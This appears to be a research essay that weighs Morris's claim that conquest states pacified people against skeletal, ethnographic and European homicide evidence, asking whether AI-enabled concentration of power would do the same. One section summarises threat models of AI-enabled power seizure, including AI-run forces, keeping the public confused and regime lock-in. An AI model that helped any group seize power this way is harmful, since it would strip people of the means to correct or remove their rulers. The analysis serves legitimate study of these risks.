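# Would AI-enabled power consolidation pacify the world as conquest states are said to have done?

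## The claim that conquest made people safer, and its extension to AI

Some historians and social scientists hold that wars of conquest made people safer over thousands of years. In their account, victors absorbed their neighbours into larger states, the rulers of those states suppressed fighting among their subjects, and people became less likely to be killed by one another. Thomas Hobbes argued for something close to this view in the seventeenth century, and Ian Morris, a historian and archaeologist at Stanford University, has since developed it into a full theory of history. The claim matters for artificial intelligence because AI may allow one government, company or small group to gather far more power than anyone holds today. Such power might bring the kind of peace that Morris credits to the old empires, or a tyranny that nobody could remove.

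A conquest state is a state that grew mainly by defeating and absorbing its neighbours. Pacification is a lasting fall in violent deaths among the people under one government, whatever the cause of the fall. Violent deaths include deaths in war, private violence (killing by individuals, gangs, clans or feuding groups) and state killing (deaths that a government inflicts on people under its control by execution, massacre, forced labour or deliberate famine). A king who stops the feuds in a province and then starves its people has pacified it only if the famine kills fewer people than the feuds did. The definition does not consider liberty, so a people can be both pacified and badly oppressed.

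### Hobbes, Elias and Tilly

Hobbes argued in *Leviathan*, written during the English Civil War, that people with no common power over them can never be secure. He wrote that "covenants, without the sword, are but words", meaning that promises bind only when someone can punish those who break them. Otherwise, each person has to rely on his own strength, and small groups live by robbing one another. Hobbes's remedy was to hand all power to one man or one assembly, who would keep the peace by terror. He called the result a commonwealth by institution if people agreed to it among themselves, and a commonwealth by acquisition if a conqueror spared their lives in return for obedience.

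Hobbes thought it hardly matters whether people choose their sovereign or are conquered. In the chapter *Of Dominion Paternal, and Despotical*, he reasons that people choose a sovereign out of fear of one another and submit to a conqueror out of fear of him, but that the sovereign has the same rights in both cases. He grants that people can imagine many evils coming from unlimited power, but replies that perpetual war is much worse. Hobbes says he reached these conclusions by deduction, and he compares only an unlimited sovereign with no sovereign at all. He thought limited sovereignty incoherent, since whoever can limit the sovereign holds the greater power. Modern readers have more than those two conditions to choose from, and anyone who used AI to seize power today would mostly displace governments that already keep some sort of order.

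The German sociologist Norbert Elias supplied a history for the theory in *The Civilizing Process* (1939), which argues that European kings slowly took the use of force and the collection of taxes away from the nobility. Warriors became courtiers, who got ahead by self-control, and their habits spread to other classes. Prospect's *Book review* (2014) of Morris's book quotes his summary of Elias, in which the upper-class men who had done most of the killing gradually gave up force. The Second World War seemed to refute Elias soon after he published, but Morris thinks later counts of European homicides have shown that Elias was right.

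Charles Tilly, an American sociologist, compared the same kings to organised criminals. A racketeer creates a danger and then charges people for protection from it, and Tilly thought that many European rulers did the same. They fought rivals abroad, disarmed rivals at home and taxed their subjects to pay for both. They gave protection first to the allies whose money and support they needed. Ordinary people got courts, rights and representative bodies largely where they resisted hard enough to force concessions. Tilly's best-known line is "war made the state, and the state made war". Peter Turchin, who looks for general laws in history, reports in *A Productive Way of War* that Morris prefers to end it with "and the state made peace". Turchin thinks Morris is fundamentally right. All three agree that violence built states, but they disagree about what the states then did with their power.

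### Morris's mechanism

Morris (2012) begins his argument in *The Evolution of War* with farming. At the end of the last ice age, the plants and animals best suited to domestication clustered in a band that Morris calls the lucky latitudes, roughly 20 to 35 degrees north in the Old World and 15 degrees south to 20 degrees north in the Americas. People there took up farming first, and their numbers grew. Foragers who lose a fight can usually move away and start again, but a defeated group of these farmers had little empty land to flee to, and fleeing meant abandoning cleared fields, terraces and irrigation works. The anthropologist Robert Carneiro called this condition circumscription, and the sociologist Michael Mann later called it caging.

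Caged losers often ended up inside the victors' society. The enlarged society needed a stronger government to hold together, and its rulers had two practical reasons to stop their subjects from killing one another. A people at peace with itself could field a better army against outsiders, and it could pay more in taxes. Morris (2014), in *War, What Is It Good For?*, an article adapted from his book of that year, argues that well-behaved subjects were easier to govern and tax than murderous ones. The economist Mancur Olson modeled the tax motive, with the ruler as a "stationary bandit" who gains when the people he taxes prosper. Goodwill played little part. Morris told Wiblin and Harris (2022), in *#134*, an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, that governments "scare their people straight", and that the people who create governments are those best at using force.

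The process was slow. States generally appeared three to four thousand years after domestication, the earliest around 3500 BCE in what is now southern Iraq and south-west Iran. Competition then kept the process going. Walls, bronze weapons, disciplined infantry, chariots and massed iron-armed troops each required more organisation than the last, so societies that adopted them had to strengthen their governments, and stronger governments pacified more thoroughly. By the start of the first millennium CE, Rome and Han China each ruled more than fifty million people. The *Prospect* reviewer adds that empires push war out to their edges and so allow peace inside. This benefits the people inside, but counting only the violence within the frontier would leave out some of the harm.

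Morris calls wars of this kind productive because they leave behind larger, safer and richer societies, and he calls wars that break such societies up counterproductive. His main example of counterproductive war is Eurasia between about 200 and 1400 CE. Horse nomads from the steppes could raid the farming empires, and no empire controlled them for long. Rulers also never found a lasting way to keep armies strong enough to hold distant frontiers but not strong enough for their generals to seize power. Empires repeatedly rose and broke up. Wars between states became smaller and killed fewer people, but Morris thinks the overall risk of violent death rose because weaker states could do less to prevent other kinds of killing. Guns eventually closed the steppes to the nomads, and ocean-going ships carried European conquest across the world, which brought a new run of productive wars.

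Morris sorts wars by their results, so the statement that productive wars make people safer is true by definition. His substantive claims are that productive wars outweighed counterproductive ones over the long run, and that war caused the increase in safety. He also says that the benefits arrive only over very long periods, "maybe decades, maybe centuries". Nobody who lived through a conquest could have known which kind of war it was, and many died before they could benefit.

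### The figures and what they rest on

Morris states his case in shares of deaths, the percentage of all deaths that are violent.

| Period | Share of deaths that were violent | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Societies before states | 10–20% | Estimates by archaeologists and anthropologists |
| Roman, Han and Mauryan empires, late first millennium BCE | 2–5% | Morris's guess |
| Eurasia's lucky latitudes, about 200–1400 CE | 5–10% | Morris's guess |
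| Whole world, twentieth century | 1–2% | 100–200 million deaths among about 10 billion lives |

Morris himself describes the figures in the two middle rows as guesses. No reliable statistics survive for either period. He reasons that the figure for the ancient empires must fall between the prehistoric and modern ones, and he places it nearer the modern one based on literature, art and scattered excavations. He then places the medieval figure between the ancient and prehistoric ones. The fall, rise and second fall in the percentages therefore reflect his interpretation of history.

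Morris's claim about causes relies on those rows. The psychologist Steven Pinker attributes the modern decline in violence to many forces and motives. Morris thinks one underlying cause, war, is enough, and his stated reason is that the ancient decline looks so much like the modern one. If the size of the ancient decline is a guess, the resemblance is weak evidence for a single cause.

Morris calculated the twentieth-century figure by dividing violent deaths by the roughly ten billion people who lived during the century, but about six billion of them were still alive when it ended. That makes his comparison with the Stone Age flawed, because everyone who lived then has died. Dividing 100–200 million by the roughly four billion people who died between 1900 and 2000 gives about 2.5 to 5 percent. On these round numbers, the rate of violent death has fallen between twofold and eightfold since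 the Stone Age, compared with Morris's tenfold, and the twentieth century looks no safer than his guess for ancient Rome. The sources also differ on what the 100–200 million covers. The 2014 article counts wars, genocides and government-made famines, while *In the long run, wars make us safer and richer*, a Morris essay from the same year reprinted in Gulf News, also includes riots and murders.

A different correction strengthens Morris's case. Because people now live longer, the number of people killed by others per 100,000 inhabitants per year has fallen further than the share of all deaths caused by such violence. In a stable population with an average life of 30 years, about 3,300 of every 100,000 people die each year, so a 15 percent share means about 500 violent deaths. With an average life of 67 years, a 3 percent share means about 45. The annual rate has therefore fallen about elevenfold,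 while the share has fallen fivefold, provided that the prehistoric estimate holds. That estimate depends heavily on which skeletons and which peoples one counts.

Morris acknowledges exceptions. Nearly one Serb in six died of violence, disease or hunger between 1914 and 1918. He estimates that by 1913 violence caused barely 1 percent of deaths in Western Europe and its settler colonies, and probably less than 5 percent in most of the great empires. The share had been far higher in the sixteenth-century Americas and the late nineteenth-century Congo. He also writes that dictatorships "tend to shoot, starve, and gas a lot of people". His thesis is about the average over ten thousand years, so it allows for governments that were much worse.

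### From conquest to AI

AI-enabled consolidation is a large shift of coercive, economic or political power to one government, group or person, made possible by AI. It comes in degrees. Rose Hadshar's 2025 profile for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, *Extreme power concentration*, covers the extreme end, where a handful of people make all the important decisions about the future. Hadshar describes several ways this could happen. A small group could seize a state with AI-run forces, an AI company or country could grow so rich that existing institutions stop mattering, and those in the lead could use AI to keep everyone else confused about what was happening. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that the shift could take place within a country or between countries. The two cases could affect violence differently, since a dictator who takes over one of several great powers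 does not end war among them by doing so.

Hadshar's profile presents the argument for pacification as an objection to her own view. If one country held all the power, the risk of great-power war "would fall away". If only one actor had the most dangerous technologies, fewer people could misuse them. And rulers certain of staying in power forever would have less reason to censor or torture. Hadshar finds the case for a good outcome under such rulers plausible but not very convincing. She answers that there are other ways to manage the dangers, and that a race for total power could itself make conflict more likely. She adds that a few people with unchecked power can commit atrocities, as the Khmer Rouge did when it killed a quarter of all Cambodians in four years. With AI to enforce its rule, such a regime might also become locked in, meaning that the regime or its aims could not be changed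 for a very long time.

In Hadshar's hopeful case, rulers treat people gently because they need nothing from them and fear nobody. This fits badly with Morris's account, in which kings kept the peace because they were insecure. They had enemies across the border and needed taxes and soldiers from the people they ruled. The two explanations could both be true, but the historical record of conquest states supports only Morris's, so it isn't evidence that rulers made secure by AI would be gentle.

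AI-enabled consolidation would also start from a much lower rate of violence. Morris's figures suggest that conquest states began with societies in which 10 to 20 percent of people died violently, and he cites a United Nations figure of 0.7 percent for the years since 2000. A ruler who stopped every killing today could remove only that 0.7 percent, so most of the possible gain lies in preventing a catastrophe that has not yet happened. That gain could be very large, since American war games in 1983 suggested that a nuclear war with the Soviet Union would kill about a billion people.

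Concentrated power does not by itself imply either peace or permanent disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the means of correction fail. Optimists need a similar explanation for why peace would follow, and theirs rests on four premises.

1. **Large states lowered violent death.** If people before states were less violent than Morris thinks, or people in early states more so, there is little to explain. The next section, on measuring violent death before and after states, tests this.

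2. **Conquest and state power were the cause.** Violence could have fallen for other reasons, such as trade, religion or changing manners. The premise also joins two claims, that conquest built the states and that the states then kept the peace, and a consolidation of power without war would need only the latter. The sections on European homicide and on peoples before and after conquest take this up.

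3. **The gain exceeded the killing by states.** Fewer feuds and raids have to outweigh the massacres, famines and forced labour that powerful governments made possible, along with the deaths in the conquests themselves. The section on the killings that states commit does this sum.

4. **The same causes would operate under AI.** Someone can accept everything Morris says about the past and still reject this. It depends on what made rulers protect their subjects or prey on them, and on which of those conditions AI would remove, and each of these has its own section. Later sections add the evidence on surveillance and policing today, ask whether one dominant AI power would end war between states, and compare three routes to concentrated power.

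## Measuring violent death before and after states

To test whether large states reduced violent death, researchers need one figure for life before states and another for life under them. Archaeologists estimate violent death from wounds on skeletons. Anthropologists ask about killings in societies that have no state, or had none until recently. Historians use written records of murders and wars, but almost all of these come from states, so they cover only one side of the comparison. When researchers compare written records with skeletons or interviews, some of the difference in results will come from the different methods.

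### How each kind of evidence misleads

Skeletons provide direct evidence about the people being studied. Walker (2001), in *A Bioarchaeological Perspective on the History of Violence*, points out that several arrowheads lodged in a spine are hard to dispute as evidence of violence. Most injuries are harder to interpret. New bone around a fracture shows that it had begun to heal, so the person survived the blow. An unhealed fracture may date from the time of death or from centuries later, when soil pressed on the grave. Specialists can usually tell these apart because fresh bone tends to break at a slant, while old bone breaks squarely. They often can't tell a fatal blow from rough treatment of the corpse soon after death. The palaeontologist Raymond Dart called the earliest humans "confirmed killers", but most researchers now think he mistook damage by carnivores, and other damage done after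 death, for lethal blows.

Many killings leave no mark on bone. *Violence Before Agriculture*, a survey Thomson and Halstead prepared for a book by the philosopher William MacAskill, gives the examples of strangling, poison and an arrow that misses the bone. Old skeletons are also incomplete, so some wounds are lost. Skeletal evidence can also overstate violence, because a hunting accident can look like a killing and battlefield graves can make up too much of a sample. *Conflict, violence, and warfare among early farmers in Northwestern Europe* (Fibiger and colleagues, 2023) covers 2,363 people from six parts of Neolithic Europe. On average, 10.9 percent had a head injury and 3.2 percent had a fatal one, but at sites of mass violence about half had injuries.

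Their table also shows that head injuries track killing only loosely. In northern Spain, 12 percent of skeletons had head injuries, but only 0.5 percent had fatal ones. In Germany, 7.6 percent had head injuries and 3.5 percent had fatal ones. Counting all head injuries therefore measures fighting, and some accidents, better than it measures violent death.

Ethnographers, who spend time in a living society and describe it closely, can in principle count killings directly, but their counts are few and odd. Thomson and Halstead checked some of the original sources behind the figures for eight foraging societies and found problems. The anthropologist who studied the Murngin of northern Australia counted 100 war deaths over twenty years, felt sure he had missed some, and doubled the number. A figure for the Tiwi, also in northern Australia, covers only men aged 25 to 45. The count for the Hadza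 of Tanzania leaves out Hadza killed by their neighbours.

Outsiders had also changed these societies before anyone studied them, and scholars disagree about whether this made them more or less violent. Walker describes the view that Western trade goods and diseases caused much of the warfare that anthropologists later recorded. The archaeologist Steven LeBlanc argues instead that states had already made the foragers whom anthropologists met less violent. Both effects occurred in some places. The Yaghan of Tierra del Fuego shrank from about 3,000 people to about 400 around the time of the study that supplies their figure. In the Andaman Islands, the British hanged a man for murder, and the ethnographer heard of no murders after that.

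Written records have gaps too. Peter Brecke's Conflict Catalog, the standard list of wars since 1400, gives a global death rate from war of only one to five per 100,000 a year for most of the fifteenth century. The rate may be low partly because of peace, and probably also because some wars went unrecorded or their records were lost. Long series of homicide data come mostly from European courts. Thomson and Halstead found no worldwide homicide figure even for the twentieth century. They put deaths from war and genocide at about 60 per 100,000 a year and guess that homicide brings the total to between 70 and 80.

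### Converting between rates and shares

A cemetery gives a share of deaths, since it shows how many of the dead had fatal wounds. An anthropologist who counts killings over several years in a population of known size gets a yearly rate. Converting one into the other requires the total death rate from all causes:

share of deaths = violent death rate ÷ total death rate

If 3,500 of every 100,000 people die each year, 500 of them violently, then violence causes about 14 percent of deaths. In a modern country, where fewer people die each year, the same share means a much lower yearly risk of violent death. The yearly rate of violent deaths per 100,000 people is therefore a better measure of how dangerous a society is than their share of all deaths.

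Nobody knows the total death rate of prehistoric people. Thomson and Halstead use 3,001 per 100,000, the median of five hunter-gatherer societies that anthropologists have studied, so any error in that number directly affects their results. Converting between shares of deaths and death rates also helps check published figures. The economist Samuel Bowles published a share of war deaths for the Murngin that, combined with their recorded rate of war deaths, would imply a life expectancy of about 63 years, which is hard to believe for foragers, especially very violent ones. With the more typical total death rate of 3,001, the share falls by nearly half.

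### Keeley's and Pinker's figures

The best-known estimates come from two books. In *War Before Civilization* (1996), the archaeologist Lawrence Keeley attacked the idea that states invented war, and found that only 12 of 90 societies in his sample fought rarely or never. Steven Pinker drew on Keeley and Bowles for *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). On average, he attributed 15 percent of deaths to warfare at 21 archaeological sites, 14 percent in a set of hunter-gatherer societies, and 24.5 percent among other tribal groups, including peoples who live partly by gardening.

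The selection of cases is the weak point. All 21 sites hold multiple burials, so the sample favours massacres and leaves out the single graves in which prehistoric people often buried their dead. The most violent site, Crow Creek in North America, holds the remains of farmers. The hunter-gatherer list includes the Ache and the Hiwi of South America, but most of their war deaths came in clashes with people from states who were taking their land. The 15 percent also counts only wounds visible on bone, so if the sites were typical, the true share of violent deaths would be higher, possibly several times higher. That makes it less likely that the sites are typical.

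Thomson and Halstead conclude that 15 percent is much too high for people who lived before farming. They add that Pinker set out to compare societies with and without states and never claimed to isolate the earliest foragers. Pinker reviewed their work and called it "admirably thorough and fair", but disagreed with some of its conclusions.

In 2016, José María Gómez and colleagues published a larger dataset in *The Phylogenetic Roots of Human Lethal Violence*, covering almost 600 human populations and drawn from 249 studies, theses and statistical yearbooks. They first estimated, from how often related mammals kill their own kind, that humans should cause 2 percent of human deaths. The rate among Palaeolithic skeletons was about the same. The rate in bands and tribes was slightly above 2 percent, but the difference was not statistically significant. It was significantly higher in chiefdoms,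 which are settled societies with ranks and leaders but no state, and below 2 percent in state societies.

The low end of that comparison, which seems to support the idea that states pacify, rests on weak data. Thomson and Halstead found that the figure for the contemporary period relies on yearbooks for 2000, 2001 and 2012, together with some hundred-year-old data from parts of Poland, and so includes neither world war. They refused to use any of the figures for the last 500 years. When Gómez and colleagues sorted their data by period, the share of deaths caused by violence was significantly high in the Iron Age and the Middle Ages, when states and empires already ruled much of Eurasia. The dataset provides no evidence that violence dropped as soon as states appeared.

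### Foragers and early farmers

Thomson and Halstead re-sorted the Gómez data by how people got their food. Of nearly 13,000 skeletons of foragers from the last 11,700 years, 1.7 percent had signs of lethal violence. Adding the older Palaeolithic skeletons raises the figure to 1.9 percent. Of almost 12,000 skeletons of early farmers who lived without states, 5.2 percent had such signs. To allow for killings that leave no trace, they raised these figures to 3.4 percent before farming and 9.2 percent in early farming. At their assumed death rate, that comes to 103 and 277 violent deaths per 100,000 people a year. They admit that the adjustment involved much guesswork, but it multiplies both figures by about 1.8, so the early farmers' figure is a little under three times the foragers' with or without it. The 277 is somewhat less certain because it applies a death rate taken from foragers to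 farmers.

The skeletal evidence is weakest for the earliest periods. Only 154 skeletons in the dataset are certainly more than 14,000 years old, and two of those show signs of lethal violence. Of the 34 Palaeolithic victims, 25 came from two graveyards at Jebel Sahaba in Sudan, which date from the very end of the period. The Palaeolithic data include only one site from sub-Saharan Africa, where humans have lived longest. The rates also depend on how populations are classified. Counting all the Jomon people of prehistoric Japan as foragers would cut the rate for the Mesolithic group, the foragers who lived just before farming reached them, from 3 to 1.9 percent.

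Ethnographic rates are higher but show a similar contrast. The 29 non-state societies that the economist Max Roser listed in 2013 average 488 violent deaths per 100,000 people a year. His list mixes nomadic foragers, settled foragers, mounted hunters and gardeners. Adding ten foraging societies from a list by the anthropologist Robert Kelly lowers the average to 413, and correcting the Ache and Hiwi figures, which include infanticides and suicides, lowers it to 378. The nomadic foragers on the two lists average about 122.

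Thomson and Halstead found a median of 124 in a narrower group of eight societies, which the anthropologist Christopher Boehm considered fair models for life in the late Ice Age. This is close to 122, but it is weak confirmation because both figures draw on Kelly's data. The eight societies range from 6.6 to 330, so it means very little to speak of a typical forager society. The median for small-scale farmers was 595, almost five times the forager median. Pinker's critics therefore have a good case about nomadic foragers but a poor one about farmers without states, who were probably more violent relative to foragers than his figures imply.

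Anthropologists say the contrast arises partly because nomads escape the caging that Morris describes and partly because they own little worth raiding. Researchers still dispute how peaceful the nomads were, partly because they define war differently. The anthropologist Douglas Fry found no warfare in 20 of 28 nomadic societies. Boehm found conflict between bands in 59 percent of his sample, though much of it was single acts of revenge.

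Australia is the hardest case for the view that foragers were peaceful, because it remained a continent of foragers until Europeans came. Early observers described frequent battles that killed few people and night raids that killed many more. Of the eight societies with usable rates, the three Australian ones rank first, second and fourth. But these three are neighbours in the far north, so they may amount to one case rather than three.

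Staying in one place may affect violence more than farming does. As far as Thomson and Halstead know, every settled foraging society on record had warfare. *Violence in fishing, hunting, and gathering societies of the Atacama Desert coast* reports that 17 of 82 people from one period on the coast of northern Chile, or 21 percent, had injuries consistent with violence, five of them fatal. If many Ice Age people lived on rich coasts and riverbanks, as some researchers suspect, then the figure of 122 is too low for them. Thomson and Halstead's best guess is that most Ice Age people were nomads, because settled people leave more remains and archaeologists have found few such remains from before about 50,000 years ago.

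### Skeletons from the first states

The Middle East offers a better test than the comparison of foragers with stateless farmers, because it has skeletons from before, during and after the rise of the first states. Baten, Benati and Sołtysiak (2023), in *Violence Trends in the Ancient Middle East between 12,000 and 400 BCE*, assembled 3,539 skeletons of people aged 15 or over from Turkey, Iraq, Iran, Syria, Lebanon, Israel and Jordan. They counted weapon wounds, along with skull injuries above the line where a hat brim would sit, because falls usually injure the head below that line. They found such injuries in 323 people, or 9.1 percent. Many of the injuries had healed, so the study measures violence in general rather than deaths.

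Injuries were low in the Neolithic and peaked in the Chalcolithic, from about 4500 to 3300 BCE, when the first towns and proto-states appeared. They fell in the Early and Middle Bronze Ages, between 3300 and 1550 BCE, as kingdoms acquired law codes, courts and bureaucracies. They rose again in the Late Bronze and Iron Ages, a time of drought, collapsing states and then the Assyrian empire. On this evidence, violence increased as the first weak states formed and declined only once stronger ones followed.

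Baten and colleagues understate the fall because they convert their regression results wrongly. They ran a regression on the logarithm of the share of injured skeletons, with the Chalcolithic as the reference period. The Middle Bronze Age has a coefficient of −1.815. They take the exponential of 1.815, which is 6.14, and report a decline of about 6 percent. But 6.14 is a ratio, meaning the Chalcolithic level was about six times the Middle Bronze Age level. The exponential of −1.815 is 0.16, so the fall was about 84 percent. The same calculation puts the Early Bronze Age about 55 percent below the Chalcolithic and the Iron Age about 67 percent below it.

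Even these percentages are approximate. The researchers added 0.05 to every share so that they could take logarithms for places with no injured skeletons. Because the average share was only 0.091, the constant makes up a large part of the values in the model, and the method can't show much more than that the fall was large.

The details weaken the pattern somewhat. Two-thirds of the skeletons come from Turkey, where a simple test shows no significant change between the Chalcolithic and the Early Bronze Age (p = 0.64). The drop is clear in the Levant. The Middle Bronze Age low is based on 199 skeletons, and the Late Bronze Age sample has only 65.

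The evidence for the later rise is weaker still. Of the 333 Iron Age skeletons, 209 come from Iran, which has the highest injury share of any region, 18.6 percent against 6.3 percent in Mesopotamia. After the regression controls for region, battle sites and royal burials, the Iron Age injury share is higher than at the low point in between, but no higher than in the Early Bronze Age.

Baten and colleagues link the contrast between Iran and Mesopotamia to warfare. The concentrations of injuries match the royal inscriptions in which Mesopotamian kings recorded campaigns along their eastern borders. Baten and colleagues think that the Bronze Age states partly redirected violence towards outsiders, as both Morris and his critics would expect. Their control for royal burials separates out servants whose rulers had them killed as companions in death, and those burials had far more injuries than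 others. Separating them makes sense in a study of everyday violence, but a full count of violent deaths would have to include them.

The study also can't show whether violence fell before or after territorial kingdoms formed in Mesopotamia around 2500 BCE, because it treats the years from 3300 to 2000 BCE as a single period. Law, trade and state power grew together in these centuries, and Baten and colleagues draw no causal conclusion from this. Drought, horses, iron and population size did not account for the fall in violence when they added these factors to their regression. Such factors may matter more elsewhere. *Climate stability and low population pressure predict peaceful interactions* links peace to both conditions in the central Andes, using records of 7,983 adults.

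In 2026 Eisner and Peng reviewed head injuries in skeletons from many regions and periods. *Broken Skulls and the State!*, a summary of their review, reports that roughly 10 to 25 percent of adults had such injuries across Europe, the Andes, the Levant, North China and Mesoamerica. *The state reduces violence, though unevenly so*, another summary, reports that only 1 to 3 percent of people in ordinary burial grounds had injuries from around the time of death. Even doubled or tripled to allow for wounds that left no mark on bone, that share is well below Pinker's 15 percent. The 10 to 25 percent range certainly includes many accidents. About 18 percent of Americans today have had a brain injury, and violence caused only a minority of these.

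Eisner and Peng found no single downward trend in violence, and they write that states' "mere presence does not guarantee pacification". Violence rose and fell several times in most regions, often as states consolidated or broke up. In a few places, including the southern Andes, settled communities without a state had the lowest rates, even though the figures for early farmers elsewhere are high. Some of the highest rates come from civil wars and collapsing empires.

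An average rate of violent death over the life of conquest states has to include the deaths during their collapse, even if, as defenders of the state can fairly argue, those deaths show how much order the state had been keeping. Most conquest states did eventually fail, and people who had come to depend on them for safety were left exposed.

### Does population size explain the difference?

Critics can also accept the numbers and dispute what they mean. In 2017 the anthropologists Dean Falk and Charles Hildebolt compared chimpanzee communities, small-scale human societies and the countries that fought in the two world wars. They found that larger populations lost a smaller share of their members to group conflict. Popular Science's *Why societies experience cycles of violence and peace* reports Falk's view that population size, not type of society, explains the difference. A raid that kills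 five people kills a tenth of a band of fifty, but no raid could kill the five million people who make up a tenth of a country of fifty million.

Rahul Oka and colleagues put the argument in mathematical form the same year. They modelled deaths in group conflict as G = cP^Z, where G is the number of deaths, P the population and c a constant. The death rate is then cP^(Z−1), so if Z is less than one, the rate falls as the population grows, even if people are just as ready to fight. With Z at 0.75, a value chosen here only for illustration, a population a thousand times larger would have a war death rate 5.6 times lower. After allowing for scale, Oka and colleagues found no significant difference between small-scale societies and modern states at war, either in how many people they sent to fight or in how many of those died.

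This is a strong argument against calling people in small societies more violent by nature, but a much weaker one against the claim that large states made people safer. A person in the band of fifty does run a greater risk of dying in a raid, and pacification concerns that risk. Conquest also merges small populations into larger ones. If a hundred warring valleys become one kingdom, their people move to the safer end of the curve, which is close to what Morris says happened.

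The comparison also uses population twice, as the size of the group and as the denominator of the death rate, so any error in counting it makes death rates falsely appear to fall as group size increases. Tiny groups that had no war deaths while an anthropologist was present may be missing from lists of wars, in which case the small groups that are listed would overstate the death rate for small groups in general. The scaling argument also covers only group conflict, whereas most killings among nomadic foragers are personal, over jealousy or revenge.

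Still, if size alone lowers the death rate, then some of the reduction credited to government is due to geography, because most people in a large country live far from any enemy. Separating the effects of size and government would require studying large populations without a state, and there are hardly any.

### How the choice of baseline changes the answer

Two summary rates are available for the period after states arose. The first is roughly 32 violent deaths per 100,000 people a year. It combines 18.8 for wars, genocides and other conflicts, the average in Brecke's catalogue between 1400 and 2000, with about 13 for homicide, the European average between 1425 and 1825. This sum is rough because it applies the European homicide rate to the whole world and gives the thinly recorded fifteenth century the same weight as the twentieth. The second rate, Thomson and Halstead's figure for the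 twentieth century alone, is about 75. The table divides each earlier estimate by both rates.

| Baseline | Violent deaths per 100,000 a year | Compared with 1400–2000 (about 32) | Compared with the twentieth century (about 75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-farming skeletons, adjusted (Thomson and Halstead) | 103 | 3 times | 1.4 times |
| Nomadic foragers, ethnography (Roser's and Kelly's lists) | 122 | 4 times | 1.6 times |
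| Early farming skeletons, adjusted (Thomson and Halstead) | 277 | 9 times | 4 times |
| All non-state societies, ethnography (Roser's list) | 488 | 15 times | 7 times |
| Small-scale farmers, ethnography (Thomson and Halstead) | 595 | 19 times | 8 times |

Depending on the row and column, life under states was anywhere from slightly safer to nineteen times safer. The smaller ratios may partly reflect better medicine. One study estimated that US murder rates would be three to five times higher if the treatment of wounds had not improved since 1960. Thomson and Halstead are unsure how far to trust that estimate, but they think that with prehistoric medicine the twentieth century might have matched the foragers' rate of violent death. From 2000 to 2019, the rate was at least thirteen times lower than before farming, but two decades are too short a period to settle much, because a single very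 large war could raise the average enough to erase the difference.

The farming rows are the relevant ones for Morris's argument, because conquest states mostly absorbed settled farmers. Even on the least favourable figures, the rate of violent death in those rows is about four times the modern rate. But this is a comparison with modern states, which had courts, police and hospitals that no ancient conqueror could provide. The only evidence for ancient states comes from skeletons. In the best series from the Middle East, injuries rose with the first proto-states, fell under the stronger states of the Bronze Age and then partly rose again.

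## Did stronger government cause the fall in European homicide?

Europe has the longest written record of homicide, so it is the best place to test whether stronger government caused private violence to fall. The record can show whether private killings declined when and where rulers gained power, but not whether Europeans became safer overall, because it leaves out wars and executions.

### How Eisner built the series

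The standard homicide figures come from the Cambridge criminologist Manuel Eisner, whose *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime* (2003) combines about 390 local estimates from more than ninety historical studies with modern national statistics. The older estimates come from three kinds of document. Coroners' and surgeons' reports on bodies include victims whose killers were never found. Court records, which supply most of the estimates, list people who stood trial. Some German towns also kept lists of people they had banished, many of whom had fled after a killing.

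In 1278, for example, royal judges visiting London listed 145 homicides from the 25 years since their last visit, or about six a year. In a city of perhaps 40,000 people, that is about 15 per 100,000 a year. The table gives Eisner's averages in the same unit. Brackets mark averages based on fewer than five estimates.

| Period | England | Netherlands and Belgium | Scandinavia | Germany and Switzerland | Italy |
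|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13th–14th centuries | 23 | 47 | – | 37 | (56) |
| 15th century | – | 45 | 46 | 16 | (73) |
| 16th century | 7 | 25 | 21 | 11 | 47 |
| 1600–1649 | 6 | (6) | 24 | 11 | (32) |
| 1650–1699 | 4 | 9 | 12 | (3) | – |
| 1700–1749 | 2 | 7 | 3 | (7) | (12) |
| 1750–1799 | 1 | 4 | 0.7 | (8) | 9 |
| 1875–1899 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 5.5 |
| 1950–1974 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

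The average rate across all regions was 32 in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, 41 in the fifteenth, 19 in the sixteenth, 11 in the seventeenth, 3.2 in the eighteenth and 1.4 in the twentieth. Some of the changes in the series are artefacts. Eisner thinks the German drop from 37 to 16 mostly reflects a switch from banishment lists to court records. Our World in Data's *Homicide rates across Western Europe* (2026) still uses the series and extends it with figures from the World Health Organization and the United Nations.

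### The case against the medieval rates

Eisner believes the true fall was larger than the recorded one because early courts missed many killers. In late medieval and early modern Amsterdam, possibly only one killing in ten brought a suspect to court. Schwerhoff, Seebröker and colleagues (2021), in *Hard numbers?*, checked Eisner's database and found errors that exaggerate the fall. Historians have tended to treat years with few killings as gaps in the records and leave them out.

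One often-repeated rate, 110 killings per 100,000 people for Oxford in the 1340s, comes from a town of about 6,000. The historian who calculated it had coroners' rolls for six years and dropped the first and last because they listed fewer killings. For medieval Nuremberg, another historian left out every year without a recorded killing and got rates between 20 and 65. When the years in which clerks recorded other crimes but no killings are included, the average over eighty years is 7.5, compared with 20 in Eisner's database.

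The population figures can be just as unreliable. A better population estimate for Hertfordshire cuts its homicide rate in the early seventeenth century from 17.4 to 3.6 per 100,000 people a year. The Swedish town of Vadstena has a rate of 120 for the mid-seventeenth century, but only about 400 people lived there, so that is about one killing every two years. Towns also dominate the data, although more than 95 percent of people in early modern Sweden and Finland lived in the countryside. In three provinces of northern Sweden, the rate never rose above 4 in the sixteenth century. England has no usable records between about 1350 and 1559, so nobody can say when its rate fell during that period.

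These objections make the medieval averages much less reliable, but they don't all imply a smaller decline. The Hertfordshire correction lowers a rate from the 1600s, so it makes the fall before that date larger and the fall after it smaller. Even if the medieval average were 10 instead of 32, it would be seven times the twentieth-century figure. A large fall since the Middle Ages is still likely, though its size and starting date are guesses.

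Schwerhoff and colleagues do accept a decline in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, for which better records survive from Amsterdam, Stockholm, Frankfurt and parts of England. However, Cologne, which has the best early records in Germany, had no clear fall before 1700. Eisner (2001), in *Modernization, Self-Control and Lethal Violence*, also dated the first unmistakable decline to the early seventeenth century. Those two centuries are therefore the fairest test of any explanation for the decline.

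### Timing, place and class

Elias argued that kings took away nobles' power to use force, and that self-control then spread from nobles to the rest of society. If he was right, homicide should fall as rulers build up their courts and armies, it should fall first where rulers are strongest, and nobles should become peaceful before other people do.

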